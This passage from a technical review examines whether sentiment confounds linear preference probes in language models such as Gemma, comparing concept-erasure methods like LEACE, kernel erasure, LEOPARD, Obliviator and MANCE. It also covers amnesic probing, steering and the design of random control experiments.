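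A cut-off of 0.5 would classify 90% of these texts correctly if the groups were the same size. The guarantee in *LEACE* still holds, because it covers only convex losses. Squared error is convex and penalises the scores of −4 heavily, but a count of mistakes is not convex. Researchers often judge preference probes by the share of pairs they order correctly, so a check for leftover sentiment should include rankings as well as correlations.

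### The shape of emotion in activation space

Real models seem to represent emotion along a curve, though a fairly gentle one. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to name the emotions in human-labelled Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a linear classifier on activations from comments the model had labelled correctly. They treated the classifier's accuracy as the distance between the two emotions and drew a map that matched all the distances as closely as possible.

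The map was roughly V-shaped, with neutral comments at the point, positive emotions along one arm and negative emotions along the other. Human ratings of valence and arousal have a similar layout, because strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. The models' maps matched such ratings better than chance in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral and 34 of 80 layers of Llama.

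Choi and Weber also tried Isomap, a method that measures distance along chains of neighbouring points and so can straighten out a curve. It preserved the neighbourhoods clearly better than the linear method only when they reduced the map to one dimension. With more dimensions the two methods performed about equally well, and the team describes the emotion spaces as "almost Euclidean". Linear classifiers also told pairs of emotions apart in Gemma with an average accuracy above 90%.

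The result eases the concern about curvature, but the method could not have detected affect stored as a product. If two emotions differed only in t × n, a linear classifier would be right about half the time, and the map would place them close together. Choi and Weber also recorded the activations while the models were classifying emotions, which may have made emotion easier to read than it is in an ordinary request.

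In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek and colleagues found a similar bend in the sentence-embedding model they used to score sentiment. The average embedding of neutral sentences was off the line between the positive and negative averages, and the individual sentences lay along a curve. They concluded that neutral sentences carry some meaning beyond the absence of positive or negative feeling.

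Either shape lets affect survive the removal of a positive–negative direction. If arousal equals the absolute value of valence, and valence is symmetric around zero, the two have zero covariance, so erasing valence can leave a separate arousal coordinate intact. A linear preference probe could still use that coordinate to distinguish emotional prompts from neutral ones. The arousal figures from Peiris make this a realistic concern.

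A partial remedy is to give LEACE three labels (positive, negative and neutral) instead of two. It then makes all three averages equal, which removes up to two dimensions and would delete the direction in which neutral sentences depart from the line through the positive and negative averages. Differences in intensity among the positive prompts could remain, so a researcher with arousal ratings should also use LEACE to erase arousal.

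### How much non-linear probes recover

Several recent experiments measured how much of a concept a neural network can recover after linear erasure. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters. They took activations from the middle layer of each model and used LEACE to erase one of three concepts: the gender of the person in a biography, the safety of a response, or sycophancy. They then trained a new neural network with 128 hidden units to predict the erased concept. The table shows its average accuracy over the 13 models, both after LEACE and after a further step that removed the two directions in which the classes' variances differed most:

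| Erased concept | Always guessing the commoner label | After LEACE | After LEACE and the variance step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |

The sycophancy results resemble the example with unequal spread. LEACE had matched the averages, but the network still beat the baseline in nine of the 13 models. After the researchers also removed two directions of unequal variance, the network did hardly better than guessing. Avitan and colleagues describe sycophancy as already solved by linear methods, which is true only if those methods include the variance step. For gender and safety, the network must also have used more complicated differences.

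On Gemma-3-27B, the model in Gilg and colleagues' main experiments, accuracy after LEACE was 70.0% for gender, 68.6% for safety and 58.6% for sycophancy. None of these concepts is sentiment, so the figures are only a rough guide for affect.

A network's failure to recover a concept is also weaker evidence of erasure than it seems. On Gemma-3-12B, accuracy for gender was 53.9% after LEACE, which is chance level, but rose to 60.6% after the variance step deleted two more directions. Deleting directions cannot add information about gender, so the first network had failed to find information that was there.

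### Why kernel erasure protects against only one kernel

One way to extend linear erasure is to add non-linear features first. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two activations as if each had a longer list of features. For an activation (t, n), a degree-2 polynomial kernel corresponds to six features: a constant, t, n, t², n² and t × n. Affect in the negation example is one of these features, so a linear eraser applied to the longer list can delete it.

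Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to erase gender from word vectors. They trained a projection to hide gender from a linear classifier in a kernel's feature space, then trained a neural network to translate the result back into an ordinary word vector. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings identified gender with an average accuracy of 59%, but a polynomial classifier with different settings reached 98%. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure.

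Protection against one kernel doesn't carry over to another because each kernel has its own list of features. Suppose affect also depends on sarcasm and equals t × n × s, where s is −1 for a sarcastic sentence and +1 for a sincere one. If all three signs are independent and balanced, every feature in the degree-2 list has the same average for positive and negative sentences. A degree-2 eraser would therefore change nothing, and a degree-3 classifier would still recover affect perfectly. More powerful kernels don't solve the problem by themselves, because kernel erasure only guards against linear combinations of a kernel's features, and a classifier can also combine them non-linearly.

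On biographies, their kernel method reduced the accuracy of profession predictions only from 76.9% to 74.2%. They take this to suggest that profession information is largely separate from gender. But an eraser that leaves most of the gender information in place would also lower accuracy only slightly.

### Methods that aim for full independence

If an activation is statistically independent of affect, no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover affect from it. Several newer methods are designed to meet this stronger condition.

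Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for dimensions to delete so that the remaining activations have the same distribution in every class. Their method, LEOPARD, compares the classes' average features under a set of Gaussian kernels. Each kernel has infinitely many features, whose averages match only if the whole distributions match. In their best trade-off on biographies, LEOPARD first applied a version of LEACE and then kept 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions. A neural network's accuracy in predicting gender fell from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, and accuracy in predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

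LEOPARD can only delete dimensions, so it may have to delete a lot. In the negation example, it can hide affect only by completely deleting word tone, negation, or both.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a nonlinear erasure method. Obliviator trains a neural network to reduce a kernel measure of dependence between its output and the unwanted concept, while keeping the output closely related to the original activation. A second step rearranges the output to make the useful information more prominent, and the two steps then repeat. In the main tests on BERT, the unwanted concept could still be predicted at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance after the best earlier methods, but only at about chance after Obliviator. Erasure did more damage when the unwanted concept was strongly associated with the information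 to be kept, as is likely for sentiment and utility.

Avitan and colleagues tested Obliviator under a limit on how far accuracy on a related concept could fall. Obliviator reduced detection of the target concept to chance in only 13 of 39 combinations of model and concept under the strictest limit, and in 17 under the loosest. Their own method, MANCE, trains a neural network to detect the concept, then nudges each activation in the direction that makes detection harder. It allows only small steps in directions in which nearby natural activations vary, which is meant to protect other information. It trains a new detector every eight rounds.

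Combined with LEACE and the variance step, MANCE reached chance in 32 of the 37 combinations where the related concept lost no more than three points. The team chose the best round for each combination using the test data, so the figures for all the iterative methods they compared are probably somewhat optimistic.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, provide a theorem about when erasure is perfect. They train one network, the encoder, to turn an activation x into an erased version z, and a second network, the decoder, to rebuild x from z and the concept label c. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty for any dependence between z and c. The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of the activation's other content, U. If the decoder rebuilds every activation exactly and z is fully independent of c, then

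I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

This means z keeps all the information in the activation except the concept. On BERT's representations of biographies, a classifier could then predict gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and profession with about 74%. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was 56% to 61% at a similar level of gender erasure.

The methods differ in what they guarantee:

| Method | Aim | Guarantee |
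|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Equal average activations | On the fitting data, no linear predictor of the label beats a constant guess under a convex loss |
| Kernel erasure | No linear prediction from one kernel's features | No protection against other kernels or neural networks |
| LEOPARD | The same distribution in every class | Complete erasure only if the distributions match exactly, which training doesn't ensure |
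| Obliviator | Independence from the concept | Complete erasure only if the dependence reaches zero, which training doesn't ensure |
| MANCE | A neural-network detector at chance | None, only test results with newly trained detectors |
| Conditional autoencoder (Simai and colleagues) | Independence and exact rebuilding | Perfect erasure with no other loss under the theorem's assumptions, which training may not meet |

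An erased activation that is perfectly independent of affect may still encode something a critic would call tone. In the negation example, the conditional autoencoder could succeed by setting z equal to the word tone t, because word tone is independent of affect and the decoder can compute negation from the two together. The erased activation would then fully reveal whether the sentence contained "lovely" or "awful".

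Non-linear erasure also complicates tests of a linear preference probe. A linear probe fitted to the output of Obliviator's network is a non-linear function of the original activation. If it predicts utilities well, that may be partly due to the network's non-linear transformation. Akbari and colleagues' supervised version makes this problem worse, because it also trains the network on labels for the information to be kept, which here would be the utilities.

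### What linear erasure achieves for a linear probe

None of this makes LEACE useless for testing preference probes, because most preference probes are linear. Let s be the score of any linear probe refitted on the erased activations, and let z be a binary sentiment label. On the data used to fit the eraser, Cov(s, z) = 0. Suppose sentiment is the only reason why the activations predict utility:

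utility = α + βz + noise

If the noise is unrelated to the activations, the covariance between s and utility is β × Cov(s, z), which is also zero. This holds however the model encodes sentiment. A neural network might recover z perfectly from the erased activations, but the linear probe could not use z to predict utility.

In the negation example, if utility equalled affect, a linear probe on t and n would have zero correlation with utility even before any erasure. Affect that exists only as a product at the probe's layer and token therefore can't explain why Gilg and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.87. Avitan and colleagues' results also don't show that a linear preference probe uses the leftover information.

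The argument is weaker for graded sentiment. A binary scheme gives the same label to a mildly pleasant request and an ecstatic one, so differences in degree may remain among the positive prompts after erasure. With a numerical label, LEACE removes only the linear relation. If the model prefers intense prompts, whether positive or negative, utility depends on the absolute value of sentiment, and the probe can use an arousal coordinate to predict it.

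The probe's score is a single number, so a researcher can check it directly for sentiment. They can compare the distributions of scores for positive, negative and neutral test prompts, including their spread and skew, and then train a small non-linear classifier to predict sentiment from the score alone. If the distributions match both overall and within each topic, any affect that a neural network could find in the other 5,375 dimensions hardly matters. This check is much easier than erasing affect non-linearly, and it leaves the probe linear.

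### Routes that remain

After linear erasure, affect can still influence a result through non-linear readouts, selection of extremes, new data, and later layers that compute affect afresh.

A readout can be non-linear even if it looks like an ordinary linear classifier. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) considers classifiers that compute a linear score for each of several classes and convert the scores into probabilities. When researchers fit such a classifier to erased representations, its predictions can reveal a lot about the erased concept, and sometimes reveal it completely.

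For example, suppose each of the four kinds of sentence about food comes from a different source: "lovely" from adverts, "not lovely" from complaints, "awful" from news reports and "not awful" from private messages. A classifier can score adverts as t + n, complaints as t − n, news as n − t and private messages as −t − n, and the highest score will always identify the right source. Knowing the source is then enough to determine the affect, even though no linear predictor of affect could beat a constant guess. A preference probe that outputs one number avoids this problem, but a classifier that predicts which of several kinds of task a model will choose might not.

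Removing a confound can even create a non-linear signal. *Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) describes how confound removal can leak the confound into the data. For example, suppose a feature is 0 or 1 at random, unrelated to sentiment. By chance, a regression on the training prompts gives it a slope of 0.01, so residualization subtracts 0.01 from its value for positive prompts and adds 0.01 for negative ones. This leaves values of −0.01 or 0.99 for positive prompts and 0.01 or 1.01 for negative ones. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of cut-offs, can recover sentiment from these values without error.

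Fitting the regression on only the training data does not prevent this, because the researcher still uses each test prompt's sentiment label to calculate that prompt's residual. Oracle LEACE carries the same risk, but ordinary LEACE does not, because it does not require labels for new prompts.

*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a possible real case. The team predicted people's scores on a cognitive test and expected removing sex, age and education to make the predictions less accurate. The predictions became slightly more accurate, and the team concluded that information about these confounds had leaked in. Citing Hamdan and colleagues, they note that leakage is a particular risk when the confounds correlate strongly with the target and there are many features. Both conditions could easily hold when the confound is sentiment, the target is utility and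 the features are activations with thousands of entries. Leaked sentiment could therefore explain why a non-linear preference probe still works, or even improves, after residualization.

A difference in spread can bias the result whenever someone uses a probe to pick the best of many options. In the earlier example, the scores of positive and negative texts had standard deviations of 2 and 1. If a researcher picks the highest-scoring text from five positive and five negative ones, it will be positive about 78% of the time. With one text of each kind, it would be positive half the time, so a test that compares pairs would miss the problem.

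New data can undo the erasure because the guarantee depends on how common each kind of prompt is. In the balanced negation example, LEACE leaves word tone (t) in place because it has no covariance with affect. If only 10% of new sentences contain a negation, word tone correlates with affect at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a linear probe that uses it will track affect closely. If the researcher had fitted LEACE on those more natural sentences, it would have deleted t. The remaining coordinate, n, carries no information about affect as long as pleasant and unpleasant adjectives are equally common. A balanced set of prompts can therefore be the wrong data for fitting an eraser.

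Later layers matter when the edited activations go back into the model. Each layer of a language model contains a small neural network, which could calculate |t + n| − 1 and add the result to the residual stream. Affect would then be linearly readable again one layer after the erasure. This could change the results of an ablation experiment in which the researcher removes sentiment at one layer and observes the model's choices, but it cannot change those of a preference probe that reads the edited layer itself. To prevent this recovery, the researcher would have to erase sentiment at every later layer too, fitting each eraser on activations from the already edited model.

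## Affect spread over many directions, tokens and layers

A preference probe reads one token at one layer, so affect that exists only elsewhere in the model cannot raise its score. But when Gemma chooses between two tasks, its choice can depend on every token of the prompt and the output of every layer. To test whether tone drives those choices, researchers have to remove sentiment while the model runs, and a single removal may leave affect in other directions, at other tokens or in later layers.

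### From one sentiment direction to several

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) suggested that sentiment needs only one direction. The team filled templates for short film reviews with positive or negative words and used five methods, including the difference in means and a linear probe, to fit sentiment directions in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models. In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosines between the directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the team treated them as noisy versions of one direction. A direction fitted to 60 English adjectives even seemed to pick out positive and negative words in a French translation of *Harry Potter*.

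That direction carried much, but not all, of the sentiment. In GPT-2, the team located a circuit of nine attention heads (parts of the model that move information between tokens) that completes the template reviews. When they gave this circuit activations from a review of the opposite sentiment at the adjective and the verb, the model's prediction flipped in 97% of cases. Swapping only the component along the sentiment direction flipped it in 58%.

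Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split into more specific ones, and noticed a second direction that responds to both positive and negative words. If a model has one direction p for positive text and another direction n for negative text, the sentiment direction is p − n. Removing it leaves p + n, which separates emotional text from neutral text. If the model prefers emotionally charged tasks, a preference probe could still use p + n, much as it could use arousal.

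Redundant copies of sentiment within one activation affect some removal methods more than others. Suppose two coordinates, a and b, each equal sentiment plus some independent noise. A direction fitted to film reviews might put all its weight on a, and removing it would leave b untouched. LEACE would delete the direction (1, 1), along which both coordinates shift with sentiment, leaving only the difference a − b, in which sentiment cancels out. So LEACE handles copies of the labelled property at the token where a researcher applies it, but not copies at other tokens or emotional properties that the labels leave out.

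Khan and colleagues measured in November 2026 how much of general sentiment lies within the directions for specific emotions. They used 7,417 Reddit comments, each labelled with one of eight emotions: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear or disgust. For each emotion, they averaged the activations of its comments in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters) and subtracted the average for the other seven. The eight directions sum to zero, so together they span at most seven dimensions. The team then fitted an ordinary sentiment direction d to labelled positive and negative texts and calculated

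coverage = (squared length of the part of d inside the emotion space) / (squared length of d)

The emotion space covered between 41% and 67% of the sentiment direction, depending on the model, the texts and whether variation common in neutral text was first removed from the emotion directions. A random seven-dimensional space covers about 1% or less. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but a third or more of the sentiment direction still lies outside the emotion space.

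Even so, the emotion directions alone predict sentiment well. A probe given only a text's eight emotion scores classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.7% accuracy on the smaller model and 90.7% on the larger, compared with 91.7% and 93.5% for probes on the full activation. The gap was wider on sentences from film reviews (81.9% and 79.1%, compared with 89.1% and 91.3%). A set of directions can thus give nearly all the available accuracy without containing the whole sentiment direction, as one would expect if the information is partly redundant.

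### Sentiment at commas and names

Models also copy sentiment from emotional words to other tokens. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the earlier study, gives the clearest evidence. The team wrote stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, and had Pythia predict whether one of the two feels excited or nervous about a gala. They then replaced what the attention heads read from certain tokens with the values from a story in which the characters' tastes were reversed.

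Replacing the words before the commas, such as "John hates parties", reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two answers by 38%. Replacing only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37%, and replacing everything reduced it by 75%. About half of the information reached the answer through punctuation, which has no emotional meaning of its own. Characters' names and the word "movie" played a similar role. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text inserted after each statement of taste, the full stops mattered slightly more than the statements themselves.

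They found the same pattern in real film reviews. They selected sentences that contained at least one comma and that Pythia had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%, while removing random directions reduced it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation reduced it to 81%, so the single direction held nearly everything the model needed from the commas for this task. On longer reviews, removing the direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%.

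Gilg and colleagues read Gemma's preferences from the end-of-turn marker, which resembles punctuation at the end of a clause. The marker also affects which task Gemma picks. The team showed Gemma a pair of tasks in both orders and copied the marker's activations from the second run into the first. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases.

Copying the activation at a single layer flipped the choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34. The effect was near zero at layer 24 and below, and again from layer 35. Yet a probe can predict utilities from the marker well past layer 35. By then, later parts of the model have apparently already read the choice from the marker. Removing sentiment from the marker at layer 40 could therefore ruin a probe there without changing any choice, even if Gemma had chosen entirely by tone.

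### Layers that compute sentiment again

Early layers mostly reflect the tone of individual words. Tigges and colleagues followed GPT-2's sentiment scores through sentences such as "You never fail." The score for "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive a few layers later, once the model has incorporated "never." In 96% of 27 such examples, the score had changed sign by the tenth layer. Removing sentiment from an early layer therefore mostly removes the tone of individual words, and later layers may still compute the sentiment of the sentence from what remains.

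Later components can also compensate for damage to earlier ones, which researchers call self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reviews several reports of it, including cases where later parts of a model compensate for the removal of an attention layer. Because of self-repair, a component that matters in normal operation can seem unnecessary in an ablation experiment.

A direction fitted at one layer may also be wrong for other layers. When Gilg and colleagues fitted preference probes at layers throughout Gemma, the directions from layer 26 onwards largely agreed, but those from the early layers were almost at right angles to them. If the same is true of sentiment, projecting a direction fitted at layer 32 out of every layer would remove little sentiment from layer 10.

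Concept scrubbing addresses both problems by applying LEACE at each layer in turn. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used it to remove grammatical information from models trained to translate and to parse sentences. The team trained a linear probe on the final layer of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input sentence, to check that the grammatical information had not come back. They also found only a slight loss in the ability to translate single content words from English into Japanese, which should not need grammar. For sentiment, the equivalent checks would be a new sentiment probe at the last layer and a test of an ability unrelated to tone, such as recognising a prompt's topic.

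### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds in it. They removed the information and measured what the model could no longer do. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, whose comparison of erasure methods on BERT came up earlier, set out the procedure as four questions:

1. Can a probe predict the property from the activations, and does it fail after the removal?
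2. Does the model then do worse at its main task, such as predicting a word?
3. Does it do worse than after the removal of the same number of random directions?
4. Does it recover when researchers supply the property again as explicit labels?

The third question involves a rank-matched control (rank is the number of dimensions removed). The answer can depend on the removal method, as the results for detailed parts of speech show. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

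| Removal method | Accuracy after removing parts of speech | Accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection, original study | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Iterative nullspace projection, repeated | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 71.0% | 94.0% |

The repetition did not support the original study's conclusion that BERT uses parts of speech, because random deletion did more damage than iterative projection, as it also did for grammatical dependencies. Iterative projection deleted 765 directions here, while mean projection and LEACE each deleted 45.

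The fourth question is whether the removal destroyed anything else. For grammatical dependencies, supplying the labels brought accuracy to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after iterative projection. Since 97% is higher than the unedited model's 94%, the restored model must have had some help that the original lacked. Supplying the labels is therefore more useful for detecting collateral damage than for measuring how much BERT normally relies on the property.

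Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict. After mean projection or LEACE removed broad parts of speech, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. A similar breakdown would be useful for preferences. If Gemma chooses partly by tone, removing sentiment should mainly change its choices between a cheerful task and a grim one. If removing sentiment changes just as many choices between two neutral tasks, it has probably damaged something else.

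### Removing a whole emotion space

Khan and colleagues ran this kind of test on the entire emotion space rather than a single direction. They removed that space from the tokens of each text, at layer 14 of the smaller Qwen model and layer 18 of the larger, and had the models label 600 tweets and 600 film-review sentences as positive or negative. They repeated this with "denoised" emotion directions, from which they had subtracted the main component of variation in neutral text.

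| Model and texts | Accuracy before removal | After removing the original emotion space | After removing the denoised emotion space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 87.2% | 77.8% | 78.5% |
| 3B, tweets | 87.5% | 77.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 89.5% | 88.0% | 88.7% |
| 3B, film reviews | 91.0% | 86.8% | 90.7% |

Even in the worst case, the models' accuracy stayed far above the 50% expected from guessing, although up to seven dimensions had been removed. Those dimensions alone had allowed a probe to classify nearly nine in ten tweets correctly.

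The location of the edit may explain part of this. The team edited only the text's own tokens, at a single layer, and not the surrounding prompt or chat markers. If attention heads in earlier layers had already copied sentiment to the markers after the text, as they copy it to commas in Pythia, the edit would not have removed it there. The edit also left in place the part of the sentiment direction outside the emotion space.

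Removing seven random dimensions lowered the score on tweets by only 0.8 points for the smaller model and 0.5 for the larger, compared with more than nine points for removing the emotion space. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations more, and a bigger change might do more harm whatever it removes. Khan and colleagues measured the energy of each edit, which is the squared length of the change divided by the squared length of the original activation. In the smaller model, the energy was 4.66% for removing the original emotion space and 0.77% for removing a random space. In the larger model, the figures were 8.10% and 0.35%.

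They therefore scaled the emotion removal down for each text until its energy matched that of the random removal, and averaged over 50 random spaces. On tweets, the loss from removing the original emotion space was now 2.39 points larger than from random removal in the smaller model and 1.10 points larger (about seven tweets out of 600) in the larger model. All four effects on tweets, including those for the denoised directions, stayed significant after correction for multiple tests, but for the larger model a second procedure gave intervals that included zero. On film reviews, the extra losses were between 0.15 and 0.66 points, and none was significant after correction.

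This matching makes the test fairer but much weaker. The edit's energy grows with the square of the fraction removed, so reducing it from 4.66% to 0.77% means removing only about 40% of the emotion component. In the larger model, the fraction is about 20%. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) explains that shrinking a coordinate, unlike erasing it, leaves every linear score available, because a refitted probe can use a larger weight. After the matched edit, most of the emotion signal was still present and pointing the same way. The drop from about nine points of extra loss to one or two therefore does not mean that emotion directions hardly matter.

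The alternative is to make the random removal larger. In the smaller Qwen model, removing 42 of the 896 dimensions at random would change about 4.7% of the energy. In the larger model, removing about 166 of 2,048 would match the 8.1%. The emotion removal could then be complete. The random control would no longer match it in rank, but reporting a rank-matched control as well would show whether the conclusion depends on which control is used.

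### A single axis with a larger effect

Another study found much larger accuracy losses from removing one direction. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, averaged the activations for each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Projecting this valence axis out of every token at every layer reduced accuracy on film-review sentences from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 84.4% to 68.6% in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 87.6% to 50.5% in Qwen3-8B. Removing a random direction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average in each model.

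Radwan's edit did more damage than Khan and colleagues' removal of up to seven dimensions, but it was also much broader, since it covered all tokens and layers. The two studies also measured different things. Khan and colleagues used the model's own answers, whereas Radwan trained a probe on unedited activations and applied it to edited ones without retraining. If such a probe fails, the edit has changed the activations along directions the probe uses, but the model hasn't necessarily lost the information, because a new probe might find it in other directions.

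A probe that isn't retrained can fail even when sentiment is still present elsewhere. Suppose every activation has a component of about 10 along the axis, slightly more for positive sentences and slightly less for negative ones, and the probe gives it a weight of 0.5. Setting the component to zero lowers every score by about 5. The probe's threshold is then too high, and it may label every sentence negative even if its other inputs still separate the two groups. Qwen3-8B's 50.5% is about what a probe would get by giving nearly every sentence the same label. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments on film-review sentences by replacing the component with its average instead of zero.

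A random direction probably contains little of any component that all activations share, so removing one would not expose this artefact. Radwan also tested only three random directions per model, which is too few to support the reported gap of 196 standard deviations for Qwen3-8B. Retraining the probe and checking the model's own answers would show how much of the loss is real. Even so, Pythia's fall from 100% to 62%, measured from its own answers, supports Radwan's broader finding that removing one direction everywhere can seriously damage sentiment classification.

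### A preference vector that steers but can be removed

Preferences show a similar redundancy. When Gilg and colleagues repeatedly projected out preference probes on Gemma, only the first direction generalised to unseen topics. But when they used the directions to score tasks while Gemma played about 20 different personas, the second direction's median correlation with a persona's utilities was 0.55, close to the first's 0.58. A third direction worked about as well for personas with positive or intrinsic values (around 0.50) but poorly for personas that reverse the usual preferences (around 0.16). The second direction's success may be partly due to topic, since a persona can change how much Gemma likes whole subjects. Still, the result shows that removing one preference vector leaves plenty of information about preferences behind.

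Gilg and colleagues then tested whether Gemma's choices depend on the preference vector. They projected it out of every token at one or more layers, repeated each choice three times, and compared the most common answer with the original one. The two matched for 98% to 99% of pairs. This held even at layer 23, where steering with the same vector controls the choice almost completely.

Redundancy can explain why steering along one direction changes a model's choice even though deleting that direction does not. Imagine that a model adds up ten copies of each task's value and picks the task with the higher total. Task A has a value of 1 in every copy and task B has 0, so A leads by 10 to 0. Deleting one copy leaves A ahead by 9 to 0. With all ten copies intact, adding 20 to B's value in one copy makes B win by 20 to 10.

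The two interventions can also differ in size, because removal takes away only as much of a direction as the activation contains, whereas in steering a researcher chooses how much to add. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, the strongest steering added a vector 6% as long as an average activation. If tasks normally differ by only a small fraction of that along the preference vector, steering pushes the model well beyond its usual range. The resulting effect may be larger than the vector's effect on ordinary choices.

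In the controls, removing a random direction changed 3% to 25% of choices, more than removing the preference vector did. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, and that a random one overlaps with some of them. They also consider whether any single direction out of 5,376 is too small to matter, and note that ruling this out would require removing a larger subspace. But the controls also removed only one direction each, and some changed up to a quarter of the choices.

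Another possible explanation is that the two edits removed different amounts of energy (squared length), even though they had the same rank. Removing a random direction removes, on average, 1/5,376 of an activation's squared length, which changes the activation by about 1.4% of its length. Removing the preference vector may remove much less if the vector is nearly orthogonal to the large components that all of Gemma's activations share. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, random edits of equal rank removed too little energy for a fair comparison, whereas here they may have removed too much.

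Radwan found the opposite mismatch for valence. Removing the valence axis hurt the Qwen models most, but adding it during generation had no reliable effect on the sentiment of their text. The correlation between steering strength and the resulting sentiment was below 0.05 in Qwen models, compared with 0.32 to 0.45 in Llama and Mistral models. This may be because Radwan measured removal with a probe on the activations and steering by the text the model wrote, and a probe can read sentiment from a direction that has little influence on the text.

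Gemma was among the models that Radwan could not steer with a valence axis, but Gilg and colleagues steered its choices with a preference vector. This is weak evidence that the two directions differ, because the studies measured different outcomes (the tone of generated text and the choice between tasks) and neither tested both directions on both outcomes.

### Interpreting unchanged choices

Suppose a researcher removes sentiment from Gemma and its choices stay the same. The natural conclusion is that Gemma does not choose by tone, but it is only one of several possible explanations:

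| Possible explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Affect survives in other directions | Train new probes for sentiment, arousal and particular emotions on the edited activations |
| Affect survives at other tokens | Remove it at every token, including punctuation and turn markers |
| Later layers compute it again | Train a sentiment probe at the last layer, or scrub every layer |
| The removal came too late | Repeat it at earlier layers, before the model has settled on a task |
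| The choices were too one-sided to change | Use pairs between which the model is nearly indifferent |
| The model does not use sentiment for these choices | Rule out the explanations above |

The most useful check is to have the edited model do a task that clearly requires sentiment, such as labelling the tone of the same prompts. If its accuracy is still 78%, as for Khan and colleagues' models on tweets, it retains enough information about sentiment to choose by tone, so unchanged choices are only weak evidence that tone doesn't drive them. The evidence is much stronger if labelling accuracy falls to about 50% while 98% of the model's choices stay the same. A small doubt would remain, because the model could use one representation of tone to label text and another to choose.

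Measuring probabilities instead of final choices makes the test more sensitive. If a model's probability of choosing a task falls from 95% to 60%, it will usually still choose that task, so counting changed choices would miss most of the effect. In the study of film reviews, removing sentiment cut the gap between the model's scores for the two answers by 71%, while accuracy fell by 38 points.

If choices change after sentiment is removed, random controls show whether any edit of that kind would have changed them. If choices stay the same, a random control that changes some of them shows that the experiment could have detected an effect. Gilg and colleagues' random directions provide this evidence for the preference vector, since they show that removing a single direction can change Gemma's choices.

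Rank-matched controls remove as many dimensions as erasing sentiment does, and energy-matched controls change the activations by the same amount. Even together, they may not be enough, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. At the layer Khan and colleagues chose in the smaller Qwen model, one component explained 99.7% of the variance in activations on neutral text. Random directions are spread evenly over all 896 dimensions, so they mostly fall where activations hardly vary and where erasure may do little damage. Sentiment directions come from real activations, so they are more likely to overlap with the components the model uses for many purposes.

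Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that future work use data-aligned controls, which are comparison directions that also come from real activations. One such control is a direction fitted again after shuffling the sentiment labels. This direction will tend to follow the components along which activations vary most, but it will have no systematic relation to sentiment. A stricter control uses a real property that should not affect the choice, such as formality or the language of the prompt. If removing formality changes as many choices as removing sentiment, with the same rank and energy, the changes are not evidence that the model chooses by tone.

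## How erasing sentiment can also remove information about value

Erasure can also fail by removing too much. If a model tends to value pleasant tasks, tone partly predicts value. An edit that hides tone from every linear probe must then also hide the part of value that tone predicts. As a result, a preference probe may do worse after the erasure even if it never used tone.

### What a correlation of 0.8 costs

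Suppose that tone, t, and the value a model places on a task, v, each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. A regression of v on t predicts v as 0.8t, which accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in value. Regressing out tone leaves v − 0.8t, which contains the other 36% of the variance. This remainder has a covariance of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 with value and a standard deviation of √0.36 = 0.6, so its correlation with value is 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.6. If a probe measured value perfectly, regressing out tone would therefore lower its correlation with value from 1 to 0.6.

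Probes that do rely on tone can fall by less:

| Probe score | Correlation with value | Correlation after regressing out tone |
|---|---|---|
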